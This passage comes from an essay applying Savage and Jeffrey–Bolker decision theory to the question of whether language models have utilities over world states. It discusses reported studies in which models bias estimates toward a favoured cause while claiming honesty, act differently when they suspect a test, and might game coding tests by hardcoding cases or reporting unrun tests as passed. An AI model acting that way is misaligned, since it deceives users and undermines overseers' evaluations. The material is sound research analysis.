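| Reply "A" | A patient in the north gets the dose | The dose spoils |
| Reply "B" | A patient in the south gets the dose | The dose spoils |

An act's expected utility depends on how probable the agent thinks each state is. Savage infers these probabilities from the agent's preferences between bets. An agent that would rather win a prize if the van runs than win the same prize if it breaks down must think the van is more likely to run. Savage proved that preferences satisfying his axioms determine a single probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

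One of the axioms requires a consequence to be equally good in every state. Without it, choices would depend only on each state's probability multiplied by the utility of what happens there. An observer could then change the probability they assign to the van running from 0.5 to 0.8, and to it breaking down from 0.5 to 0.2, divide the utilities in those states by 1.6 and 0.4, and predict exactly the same choices.

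Savage's proof requires the agent to rank every function from states to consequences. The two states and three consequences in the table allow nine functions, of which the model can choose two. Ten states and ten consequences allow ten billion. Some of these functions, which Savage calls acts, are impossible to carry out. The axiom about states is plausible only if consequences include everything that matters, for example "a patient in the north gets the dose after an easy drive". But the proof then requires an act that has this consequence even when the van breaks down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard to see how a rational agent could have preferences about such acts, though it notes that Dreier considers the problem less important. If an experimenter described such an act in a prompt, a language model would probably answer, but the answer would be little evidence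 of what the model expects vans to do.

Savage's theory also works only if the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act. This is a problem for language models because most of their effects depend on how a reader responds. Whether the driver follows an instruction depends on its wording, so "the driver complies" can't be a state. A state would have to specify whether the driver would comply with each possible wording, such as "the driver would comply with a polite message but not with a blunt one" if there were only two. Ten wordings give 2^10 = 1,024 such states. Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem by letting the probabilities depend on the act.

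### What the model would need

A language model needs three things before this kind of utility function can describe what it wants:

- It needs a representation of the world outside the text, including things that nobody has mentioned.
- It needs beliefs about what its own words would cause.
- It needs to distinguish a fact from a sentence. "The dose has arrived" can appear in its context when the dose has not arrived.

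*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gave models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. The models' later answers were spread across all ten, and the paper found no particular choice behind them. When the context instead contained a line giving the secret choice as number 8, that option received about 99.9% of the answer probability. So a conversation can read as if a model had made a choice when it had made none. The paper doesn't conclude that models are unable to keep a hidden choice. In this game, writing the choice down was enough to create it, whereas writing about the dose doesn't change the dose.

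### Evidence of internal world models

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" is ambiguous. Some researchers use it to mean a representation of the current state of the world, and others use it to mean a model that predicts how each action would change that state. A language model would need both to choose a text for its effects.

*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) reviews evidence that models represent the world internally. The best-known case is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It represented the board simply enough that researchers could read the whole position from its internal activity with over 99% accuracy. Others found that the language model Llama-2 represents places and dates in a similarly simple form.

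Information can be present in a network without guiding what it does. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by examining how networks generalise to new tasks. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on a planet and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five ignored distance altogether. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had the true masses,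 velocities and positions as input.

In Othello, different boards can allow the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues found that their networks tended to treat such boards alike. When they trained a network to write out the board, its version often had some squares wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board.

A network that treats two situations as the same can't assign them different utilities. If a dose spoils in a fridge and nobody in the conversation would ever find out, the text could continue exactly as if the dose were good. A network that represented only what affects the next words therefore couldn't prefer the good dose to the spoiled one.

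Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use what an agent can do to infer what it must have learned. They consider an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities for what each action does. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent can work out approximately what its actions do.

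Let p be the chance that a certain action leads to a certain result. The proof gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. Over a series of tries, the result must occur either at most k times or more than k times, and the agent's first move commits it to one of these. With 100 tries and p = 0.7, an ideal agent commits to "more than k" for every k up to 69 and to "at most k" from 70 upwards. The point where it switches reveals p. In general, the error in the estimate is at most

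√(2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 when n is 101 and 0.022 when n is 1,001. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank as they mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and choose partly at random, as language models do. For agents that randomise, the result requires δ to be below one half.

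Language models now complete long tasks with software tools, so the theorem gives some reason to expect that they contain models of the files and programs they work with. It gives no such reason for a language model that only answers single questions, because Richens and colleagues also proved that agents pursuing only immediate results need no world model. Competence with files also doesn't imply knowledge of clinics. The theorem doesn't constrain u, because the agent receives its goals from outside and pursues whichever one it gets. An agent sending the dose north could therefore use the same world model as one sending it south.

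Dubois gives a much shorter argument that every language model is a world model. A world model has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for how actions change states. When text generation is described as a decision process, the states are token sequences, the actions are choices of the next token, and the rule only adds the chosen token to the sequence. Every language model therefore fits the definition, but so does a program that types at random. Because these states are texts, a utility function on them is a utility function on texts. Dubois agrees that the rule is trivial, and places the real knowledge of the world in the network's internal activity.

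*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between language models, which work on tokens, and world models, which work on the hidden states behind them. It describes the space of tokens as a projection of the space of hidden states. If so, many states of the world can correspond to the same text, and a utility function over token sequences has to give them all the same value.

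### Changing only the consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows this will go left. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it won't adapt if the pipe gets wider.

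By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent either, since it wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reward once training has stopped, because they would need retraining to behave differently. Language models also have fixed weights after training, but they may be an exception, and an experimenter can test this by using the prompt to tell them about a change.

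The decisive test for utility over world states is therefore whether the model's choice changes when the available replies stay the same and only its beliefs about their effects change. Swapping the labels in the clinic example is a simple version of this test.

A more demanding version uses probabilities. Suppose "A" sends the dose north with probability r and otherwise spoils it, "B" always sends it south, and the model switches from "B" to "A" when r reaches 0.8. If a spoiled dose has a utility of 0 and a dose in the north has a utility of 1, then a dose in the south has a utility of 0.8. In a new choice, if "A" gives each clinic a 50% chance of the dose, its utility is 0.9. The model should then choose "A" over an 85% chance of the dose going north and a 15% chance of it spoiling, which has a utility of 0.85.

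*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) comes closest to the decisive test. It asked models for accurate estimates of odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In one version, the user had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In another, the causes were swapped. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so the estimates of a model that ignored the bet should send the donation to the good cause half the time.

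All the models Betley and colleagues evaluated favoured the good cause to some extent. They report the bias as 2(p − 0.5), where p is the share of estimates on the good side. It was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, or about 90% of estimates on the good side, and 0.16 for GPT-5.6, or 58%. A tendency to give high numbers can't explain this, since the good side was above the threshold in half the cases and below it in the other half. A tendency to give numbers close to the threshold can't explain it either.

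In one case, the good cause would win if Claude Opus 4.6's answer was below 40 million. In its reasoning, the model considered 54 million, then 52.6, 48 and 41 million, and finally answered 36 million, while insisting that it was being honest. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B openly wrote in its reasoning that it should aim for the side that helped the good cause.

This result is hard to reconcile with Frankish's proposal that chatbots only want to play a "chat game", because the most accurate estimate is the same whoever gets the money. A cooperative player might, however, guess that the user would like the good cause to win. Betley and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the models were trying to please the user, by letting the estimate decide only whether the user or the friend picked the charity. Claude models leaned towards the user, but less than towards the good cause. Pleasing the user may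 therefore account for part of the effect.

The other experiments are harder to interpret. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, than when the investment was in another company. This could be an attempt to encourage the investment. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also gave more optimistic answers about whether language models would lead to human-level AI when a critical tweet merely tagged Anthropic. There was no investment to encourage there, so a favourable association with the name explains the results at least as well.

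*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) makes a weaker comparison, between models' judgments of the same dilemmas with and without a description of the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same decision both times in 84.0% of 100 dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 87.8% of 98. But the models may have already inferred the consequences from the dilemmas, in which case describing them should change nothing, so these results don't show that consequences matter little. Reversing the consequences would be a more informative test.

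### Whether the belief is just more text

One can object that these experiments change the prompt without changing any belief about the world. A model may have learned which replies usually follow which prompts, and it could respond to the words without connecting them to anything outside the text. It might, for instance, associate the words "good cause" with whichever side of the threshold they describe. Getting the information from text is not itself a problem, since people also learn about most clinics and charities that way.

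Betley and colleagues' variations count against the simplest form of this explanation. The bias persisted when they replaced the good cause with UNICEF, and it was at or near its highest when the only stake was whether the user and a friend would have to run 200 metres naked. These prompts share little wording, but in each of them one result is better for somebody.

Experimenters could also correct the information within a prompt. Suppose a prompt explains that "A" sends the dose north, and a later line adds that the dispatcher has since swapped the two routes. The original sentence is still in the context, but it is no longer true. A model that assigns higher utility to the dose going north should now reply "B". An experimenter could also have the model find the routes by running a program, or state them in another language. If the same few utilities predicted the model's choices each time,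 describing those choices as separate preferences about prompts would become increasingly artificial. A utility function that gives every prompt an unrelated number could still be fitted to the choices afterwards, but it would not have predicted any of them.

Another explanation is that models recognise a familiar type of exercise. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered nine models choices between a sure payoff and a gamble, with payoffs in money, game tokens and other goods. Many of the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, took the option with the higher expected number of units and were surprisingly insensitive to what the units were or whether a legal constraint applied. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to the setting. An agent that valued each good in proportion to its amount would also choose the higher expected number,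 but the insensitivity to legal constraints suggests that some models were doing arithmetic on the numbers in the prompt. Such models' choices would change with the stated payoffs, as the decisive test requires, even if the models had no interest in receiving them. This explanation fits the estimates of giraffe spots less well, since the prompt asked for accuracy and no standard calculation would lead a model to favour the good cause.

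### Fiction and tests

When a model writes a story in which a doctor sends the last dose north, the dose exists only in the story. If the model's utility function ranges over states of our world, the story matters only through its effects on readers, so the model should be indifferent between endings that affect them in the same way. A model that kept saving the patients when the user had asked for a tragedy might care about the world of the story, or it might just favour a certain kind of text.

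The line "Send the dose north" could also be a command in a live dispatch system, or in a copy of the system that isn't connected to any van. In the copy, a model that cares only about where the dose goes has no reason to prefer either command, so it may still pick north. The comparison would be clearer if sending the dose north required filling in a tedious form that the model would rather avoid. It should then fill in the form when the system is live and skip it when the system is disconnected. A model that did the same in both cases would more likely be following a rule about what to write.

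Similarly, a model that believes it is being tested has reason to think that its actions won't have their described effects. They may have other effects, since developers might retrain it because of what it does. Suppose that breaking a rule is worth 10 more to it than keeping the rule if the situation is real, and 2 less if it is a test. If c is its credence that it is being tested, the expected gain from breaking the rule is

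10(1 − c) − 2c,

which is positive when c is below 10/12, or about 83%. At a credence of 90%, the model keeps the rule, and at 50% it breaks it. Its utility function is the same in both cases. To infer utilities from behaviour in a test, we therefore need to know how likely the model thinks it is that the situation is real.

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues found that a model misbehaved much more often when it had described a scenario as real than when it had described it as a test. We would expect this if the model had preferences about real effects, but the researchers did not control which description it gave. Whatever led the model to describe the scenario as a test in some runs may also have made it misbehave less.

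Betley and colleagues added a note that the prompt was an evaluation, which reduced the bias towards the good cause on average. This is consistent with a model that cares about real donations, since a test probably involves none, but also with one that has learned to be more careful when someone is checking. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem changed models' awareness of being tested by intervening on their internal activity. This affected safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models.

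It is also hard to establish what a model believes about its situation. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) treats awareness of being tested as a collection of partly related phenomena, because what a model represents internally, what it writes about being tested and how it then acts don't reliably match. Making tests more realistic helps only partly. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. Developers can improve the environment, but many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in practice. A model with this information has good reason to suspect that such a task is a test, however realistic the details are.

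### Passing the tests and solving the problem

Goals about texts and goals about the world can diverge in programming. Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit and run programs, to write a function that identifies leap years. Three tests check the years 2023, 2024 and 2100. The agent could report success without running the tests, write a function that handles only those three years, or implement the general rule.

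| What the agent does | The report reads "all tests passed" | The tests pass | The function works for other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports success without running the tests | Yes | No | No |
| Recognises the three years | Yes | Yes | No |
| Implements the rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that cares only about the text of its report has no reason to prefer any of these. An agent that wants the tests to pass cares about something outside its report, which is what happens when a computer runs the code, but it is still indifferent between the last two. If recognising the years is easier than implementing the rule, only an agent that wants working software has a reason to implement the rule.

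Training may not distinguish wanting the tests to pass from wanting working software. If developers reward an agent whenever the tests pass, and the tests catch every faulty program, an agent with either goal earns the same reward. If the tests have gaps, the reward favours wanting them to pass, because an agent that exploits the gaps earns at least as much reward as one that doesn't, and more when the real problem is too hard for it.

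One way to find out which goal the agent has is to keep the tests fixed and change what happens to the program afterwards. In one version, a hospital will use the program to schedule appointments; in the other, the user will delete it as soon as the tests have passed. An agent that cares about the hospital should put more work into the first version, while one that cares only about the tests should treat both alike. Telling the agent that there are further, hidden tests would not reveal its goal, since a real solution would then be the best way to achieve either. The agent must also be able to solve the task, because otherwise a program that only recognises the test cases might just reflect a lack of ability. Betley and colleagues did a similar exploratory experiment with money transfers, and found that models put more effort into completing a transfer when they favoured the recipient.

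## Utility over propositions in Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory

An agent that wants working software, or wants the north clinic to get the vaccine dose, doesn't need a view about complete states of the world. It wants a proposition to be true, and that proposition is true in many different states. In a 1965 book, Richard Jeffrey proposed a decision theory that assigns utilities directly to propositions. Savage kept acts, states and consequences separate, but Jeffrey treats them all as propositions. "The model replies 'A'", "the van breaks down" and "a patient in the north gets the dose" all belong to the same set, and the agent has a credence and a desirability for each.

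### Acts, states and outcomes in one algebra

The collection of propositions is a Boolean algebra, which means that it contains the negation of every proposition in it, and contains "A or B" and "A and B" for any two propositions A and B in it. If propositions are sets of possible worlds, "A or B" is the union of the two sets and "A and B" is their overlap. The impossible proposition, which is true in no world, belongs to the algebra, but the agent does not rank it.

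Jeffrey–Bolker theory ranks even propositions that nobody can choose, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, takes a preference for X over Y to mean that the agent would rather learn that X is true than learn that Y is. On this reading, an act differs from a proposition about the weather only in that the agent can make it true.

The theory also has no final outcomes. One of Savage's examples of a consequence was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that the value of the swim depends on how likely the swimmer thinks a cramp is, and the value of a swim with a cramp depends on how likely drowning is. In Jeffrey's theory, propositions can be divided into more specific ones like this without end, and the desirability of each depends on beliefs as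 well as wants.

### The averaging rule and the clinic

If A and B can't both be true, their desirabilities combine as follows:

des(A or B) = (P(A) des(A) + P(B) des(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

The desirability of "A or B" is therefore the average of the desirabilities of A and B, weighted by the agent's credence in each.

1. Choose propositions E₁, …, Eₙ of which exactly one must be true, such as "the clinic uses the dose" and "the clinic wastes it".
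2. The act A is equivalent to "A and E₁, or A and E₂, or …", and these parts exclude each other. Their credences add up to P(A), so applying the averaging rule repeatedly gives des(A) = Σ P(A and Eᵢ) des(A and Eᵢ) / P(A).
3. P(A and Eᵢ)/P(A) is the conditional credence P(Eᵢ | A), the credence in Eᵢ given A. So

des(A) = Σ P(Eᵢ | A) des(A and Eᵢ).

Suppose the model in the clinic example assigns a probability of 0.9 to the north clinic using the dose if it is sent there, and 0.6 to the south clinic doing so. A dose is worth 10 if used in the north, 12 if used in the south, and 0 if wasted. The desirability of sending the dose north is then 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the desirability of sending it south is 0.6 × 12 = 7.2. Suppose also that the model has not yet decided, and has a credence of 0.7 that it will send the dose north.

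| Proposition | Credence | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| North, and the clinic uses it | 0.63 | 10 |
| North, and the clinic wastes it | 0.07 | 0 |
| South, and the clinic uses it | 0.18 | 12 |
| South, and the clinic wastes it | 0.12 | 0 |
| North | 0.70 | 9 |
| South | 0.30 | 7.2 |
| North or south | 1 | 8.46 |
| Some clinic uses the dose | 0.81 | 10.44 |

"North or south" is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 7.2 = 8.46. If the model's credence in "north" fell to 0.1, its value would drop to 7.38. The two acts would still be worth 9 and 7.2, because the value of each is conditional on the model performing it.

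A more detailed description doesn't change the result either. Suppose the van to the north is on time with probability 0.8, and the clinic uses the dose with probability 0.95 if the van is on time and 0.7 if it is late. The two cases are worth 9.5 and 7, and 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 7 is again 9. Joyce calls this property partition invariance and thinks every reasonable decision theory must have it, since people describe their decisions coarsely. Savage's formula lacks it, since his consequences have to include everything the agent cares about.

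The agent also doesn't have to rank gambles that nobody could arrange, which Savage's theory requires. Broome's example is a coin toss that decides tomorrow's weather. In Jeffrey–Bolker theory, the agent ranks propositions such as "fine weather or rain", where each part keeps the credence the agent already gives it. Jeffrey considered avoiding impossible gambles the main advantage of the theory.

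### Bolker's conditions

The mathematician Ethan Bolker found conditions under which an agent's ranking of propositions must come from some credences and desirabilities that obey the averaging rule:

- The algebra is complete and atomless. Complete means that it contains the "or" of any collection of exclusive propositions, even an infinite one. Atomless means that every possible proposition divides into more specific possible ones. This rules out a complete description of a world, which nothing could divide further, and it rules out every finite algebra.
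- The ranking is complete and transitive, which rules out gaps and cycles.
- The ranking is continuous. Roughly, if a series of propositions expands or shrinks towards A, and A is better than B, then the propositions late in the series are better than B too. This rules out an agent that prefers "north" to "south" but would prefer "south" to "north, or the clinic burns down" however improbable the fire.
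- Averaging: if A and B are exclusive and A is better, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If they are equally good, "A or B" is as good as each. This rules out an agent that likes suspense so much that it would rather hear "north or south" than either answer.
- Impartiality: a certain test of whether two propositions are equally probable always gives the same answer. This rules out an agent whose apparent credences depend on what is at stake.

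The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the assumption that the algebra of propositions is atomless with the example of a coin toss. However specific a proposition is, one can divide it further according to whether some coin would land heads or tails if tossed.

Averaging is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, and Allais's choices don't directly violate averaging. Jeffrey's algebra already has separate propositions for winning nothing and for winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400, so the agent may value them differently without a change to the domain.

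This freedom makes the theory hard to test with choices between acts. However an agent ranks a finite number of exclusive acts, some desirabilities will fit. The averaging condition has consequences only when the agent also ranks combinations such as "north or south". The agent can't choose that combination without choosing one of its parts, but it can say which news it would rather hear. There are six strict rankings of "north", "south" and "north or south", and averaging allows only the two that put "north or south" in the middle. So the averaging condition is testable if we can learn how the agent ranks propositions without relying on its choices between acts.

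### What impartiality adds

Impartiality relies on a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. The test uses two exclusive propositions, A and B, that the agent ranks equally, and a third proposition, C, that excludes both and is better or worse than they are. If the agent also ranks "A or C" and "B or C" equally, A and B must be equally probable. For example, if A and B are each worth 5, with credences of 0.2 and 0.1, and C is worth 10, with a credence of 0.2, then "A or C" is worth 7.5 and "B or C" about 8.3. "A or C" is worth less because A is more probable than B and so pulls the average further towards 5. Impartiality requires that if "A or C" and "B or C" are equally good for one such C, they are equally good for every such C.

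The explanation of the impartiality axiom assumes the averaging formula, which the theorem is supposed to derive. Broome finds this unsatisfactory but notes that one of Savage's axioms has the same defect. Jeffrey admitted that the impartiality axiom "is there because we need it".

Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, concludes that rankings that satisfy averaging but need not satisfy impartiality are too general for decision theory. Under additional continuity assumptions, each proposition in such a ranking can be assigned an increasing function of a number x. The function for a disjunction of mutually exclusive propositions is the sum of their functions, and a proposition's desirability is the x at which its function equals zero. Impartiality holds exactly when all the functions can have the form x P(A) − v(A), where P(A) is the credence in A and v(A) is that credence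 times A's desirability.

Otherwise, a ranking can satisfy averaging even though no credences fit it. Let A have the function x and B the function x³. Both equal zero at x = 0, so the agent ranks A and B equally. Let C have the function x − 2. Then "A or C" has the function 2x − 2 and "B or C" has x³ + x − 2. Both equal zero at x = 1, so A and B seem equally probable. But if we replace C with D, whose function is x − 10, "A or D" has value 5 and "B or D" has value 2, so B seems more probable than A.

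Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, compares impartiality to the parallel postulate in geometry and calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". If so, Jeffrey's theory does not avoid gambles as completely as it first appears to, although the agent still doesn't have to rank any that it thinks impossible.

### One ranking with many credences

Savage's axioms determine a single probability function. Bolker's usually don't. Set the zero of desirability at the proposition that is certain to be true. Following Broome, we can then take any number c for which 1 + c des(X) is positive for every proposition X, and replace the agent's credences and desirabilities by

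P′(X) = P(X)(1 + c des(X)) and des′(X) = des(X)/(1 + c des(X)).

The new numbers still satisfy the averaging rule, because credence times desirability stays the same for every proposition. The ranking also stays the same, because des′ increases with des.

Suppose the world divides into two equally likely cells, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth −1, and everything within a cell is equally good. The next table gives each proposition's credence and then its desirability.

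| Proposition | c = 0 | c = 1/2 | c = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good cell | 0.50, worth 1 | 0.75, worth 2/3 | 0.25, worth 2 |
| Bad cell | 0.50, worth −1 | 0.25, worth −2 | 0.75, worth −2/3 |
| Half of the good cell, or the bad cell | 0.75, worth −0.33 | 0.625, worth −0.40 | 0.875, worth −0.29 |

The three columns rank these propositions and all others in the algebra the same way, but they differ even in which cell is more probable. Because c can be any number between −1 and 1, the ranking is compatible with any credence in the good cell strictly between 0 and 1.

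The clinic example has the same ambiguity. If we take "north or south" as the zero point, a dose used in the north is worth 1.54, one used in the south 3.54, and a wasted dose −8.46. Setting c = 0.1 gives a different agent with the same preferences. It thinks the north clinic would use the dose with probability 0.985 and the south clinic with probability 0.93, but a wasted dose is now worth about −55. We couldn't tell from any ranking of propositions whether the model thinks waste is more likely but less bad, or less likely but much worse.

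Some credences are still fixed. The factor 1 + c des(X) is the same for all equally desirable propositions, so their relative probabilities never change. If a proposition is as good as the one that is certain to be true, its desirability is zero, so the factor is 1 and its credence can't change.

Credences become completely unique when desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, since any c other than zero would then make some credence negative. Broome finds it unclear what is special about such preferences, beyond the fact that they have no best or worst proposition. Joyce thinks agents should never have them, because they lead to paradoxes in which a gamble has infinite value.

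Joyce's solution is to start with beliefs as well as preferences. If the agent also ranks propositions by how confident it is in them, and this ranking satisfies its own axioms and fits the preferences, only one probability function is possible. In practice, a single independently measured credence is enough to find c, as long as the proposition's desirability isn't zero. If the agent's credence in the good cell is 0.6, then 0.6 = 0.5(1 + c), so c is 0.2, and the good cell has a desirability of 0.83 and the bad one −1.25.

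The philosopher Richard Bradley instead adds conditionals, propositions of the form "if A, then B", to the algebra. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent that also ranks these and satisfies some further axioms has unique credences. Joyce objects to the assumption in Bradley's proof that, for any propositions X and Y, some Z makes "Y and Z" exactly as good as X. If X is a thousand years of peace and Y is the end of all life, it is hard to think of a suitable Z.

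Economists who want to infer beliefs from behaviour alone have therefore had a reason to avoid Jeffrey's theory. Joyce replies that beliefs do not depend on preferences in that way. A Buddhist who has given up all desire can still think some events unlikely, though no ranking of good and bad news would reveal that belief.

### Demski's case against utilities for worlds

A utility function on worlds always gives a desirability to every possible proposition, namely the expected utility if that proposition is true. It is less obvious that desirabilities have to come from worlds. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that they don't. The essay's target is a view called reductive utility, which makes three claims:

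- The possible worlds are, more or less, the possible physical configurations of the universe.
- A rational agent's preferences come from a utility function on these worlds.
- A computer could calculate this function to any desired accuracy.

On this view, the utility function of an agent that cares about people must identify them from a list of particle positions. Demski proposes starting from what the agent can think about. The agent can then assign a desirability to "the patient recovers" without knowing how to evaluate any complete world, and it can value facts about tables as directly as facts about quarks. Bolker's atomless algebra suits this proposal because it contains no complete worlds.

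Demski argues against the third claim with the example of a button that the agent may push on any day. The utility is 10 if the agent ever pushes the button and −10 if it never does. A world can be written as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the push and a 0 for every other day. A program that reads the string can return 10 when it reaches a 1. But if the string contains only zeros, the program can never return −10, because a later digit might still be a 1. So no program computes this simple utility function.

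The agent can still have an ordinary expectation. Suppose it gives a credence of 1/4 to never pushing the button, 3/8 to pushing it on the first day, and 3/16 to pushing it on the second, halving each day after that. After n days without a push, its credence that it will ever push the button is 3/(3 + 2ⁿ).

| Days without a push | Credence in ever pushing | Desirability of the situation |
|---|---|---|
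| 0 | 0.75 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.43 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −4.5 |

These numbers are easy to calculate. Pushing the button is worth 10 for certain, so the agent would push it at once.

In a review of the essay, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy disputes most of this. Kosoy agrees that defining utility on fundamental physics is a real problem, because an agent would have to change the function's domain whenever its understanding of physics improved. But Kosoy argues that Jeffrey's theory only hints at a solution, since it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how the agent should revise their desirabilities after an observation. Kosoy also considers the theory unnecessary and points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps a utility function and changes how the agent calculates expectations, though it has problems of its own.

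In Kosoy's sharpest reply, somebody picks a computer program at random, and the agent pushes the button on day n if and only if the program stops after n steps. A computer can calculate the probability of any pattern of pushes over a finite number of days, because it only has to run programs for that many steps. But the probability that the agent ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program ever stops, which is known as Chaitin's constant and is not computable. One can approach it from below by running more programs for longer, but without learning how close the estimate is. Demski's expectations were easy to calculate because the example used convenient credences.

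Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Such functions can have other drawbacks, such as leaving an agent with no best plan. For example, if a push on day n were worth 10 − 1/n and never pushing were worth less than any push, waiting one more day would always be better than pushing now, but waiting forever would be worst of all.

Demski later conceded that the essay had set up a false dichotomy by combining separate points. Kosoy's counterexample weakens the point about computability, but the claim that an agent can value propositions without first valuing worlds doesn't depend on computability.

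London and Mohseni (2025) model such agents in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same orange, and at first each considers only dividing it or fighting over it. Then they notice that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind. In Jeffrey's terms, they have split "we divide the orange" into more specific propositions. Suppose the arborist gave equal credence to keeping the seeds, worth 8, and keeping the rind, worth 2, and so valued dividing the orange at 5. Once these are separate options, the arborist can propose keeping the seeds and expect 8. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, pausing to make such distinctions has a positive expected value.

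### Richness and austerity

In 2025, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein gave a different argument for Jeffrey's framework. They derive two requirements from the idea that an agent is part of the world it thinks about. Richness requires a model of the agent's attitudes to include every proposition the agent can consider, even ones about itself, such as "I will reply 'A'" or "tomorrow I will be less confident". Austerity requires the model to leave out whatever the agent thinks is impossible.

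Savage's framework meets neither requirement. In it, the agent has no credences about its own acts and must rank acts that nobody could carry out. Jeffrey's algebra includes the agent's acts, and the agent doesn't have to rank impossible ones.

Richness matters when an agent plans around its own later behaviour. A model that books a van today needs some expectation about which clinic it will choose tomorrow. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that an agent with credences about its own acts seems to view itself as a spectator would, not as someone deciding what to do. It adds that this may have no practical consequence. In the clinic example it has none, since the credence of 0.7 in "north" affects the value of "north or south" but not the comparison between the two acts. The framework still seems incomplete, because nothing in the algebra marks "I reply 'A'"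 as under the agent's control and "it rains" as outside it. Herrmann thinks the framework needs an addition here.

Austerity has a more technical difficulty, which Joyce describes in the book chapter *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*. Suppose the model becomes certain that it will send the dose north. Sending it south and throwing it away now both have a credence of zero, so the formula would divide by zero, and neither act has a desirability. Yet the model should still be able to think that sending the dose south would have been better than throwing it away, and it might cite this in explaining its decision. Joyce's remedy uses a kind of conditional probability that is well defined even when the condition has a probability of zero. The agent can then evaluate propositions that it is certain are false, so the remedy gives up strict austerity.

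The atomless algebra also contains infinitely many propositions, more than any real agent has considered. London and Mohseni's agents start with a coarse algebra and refine it as they go. Joyce similarly interprets Bolker's assumption as a requirement that the agent could extend its attitudes consistently to finer propositions. On this interpretation, an agent with attitudes to only a few propositions can still violate the theory, but only if those attitudes have no consistent extension.

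### Good news and good effects

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein distinguish a framework for describing attitudes from a rule for choosing. Jeffrey's rule was to choose the act with the highest desirability, which measures how good it would be to learn that one performs the act. The best-known objection to Jeffrey concerns this rule, because an act can be good news without having good effects.

Broome illustrates this with a dilemma from the philosopher David Lewis. You and your twin decide separately whether to be nice or nasty, and you care only about your own reward.

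| | Twin is nice | Twin is nasty |
|---|---|---|
| You are nice | 5 | 0 |
| You are nasty | 7 | 1 |

Suppose you and your twin think so alike that you give a credence of 0.9 to your twin doing whatever you do. Being nice then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and being nasty has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Under Jeffrey's rule, being nice is therefore the better choice, as it is whenever the credence is above 7/11, or about 0.64. But your decision has no influence on your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you get more by being nasty. Broome reports that most people think being nasty is the rational choice here. Someone with purely selfish aims faces the same problem when deciding whether to join a union, because joining is evidence that many similar people will join but doesn't cause them to.

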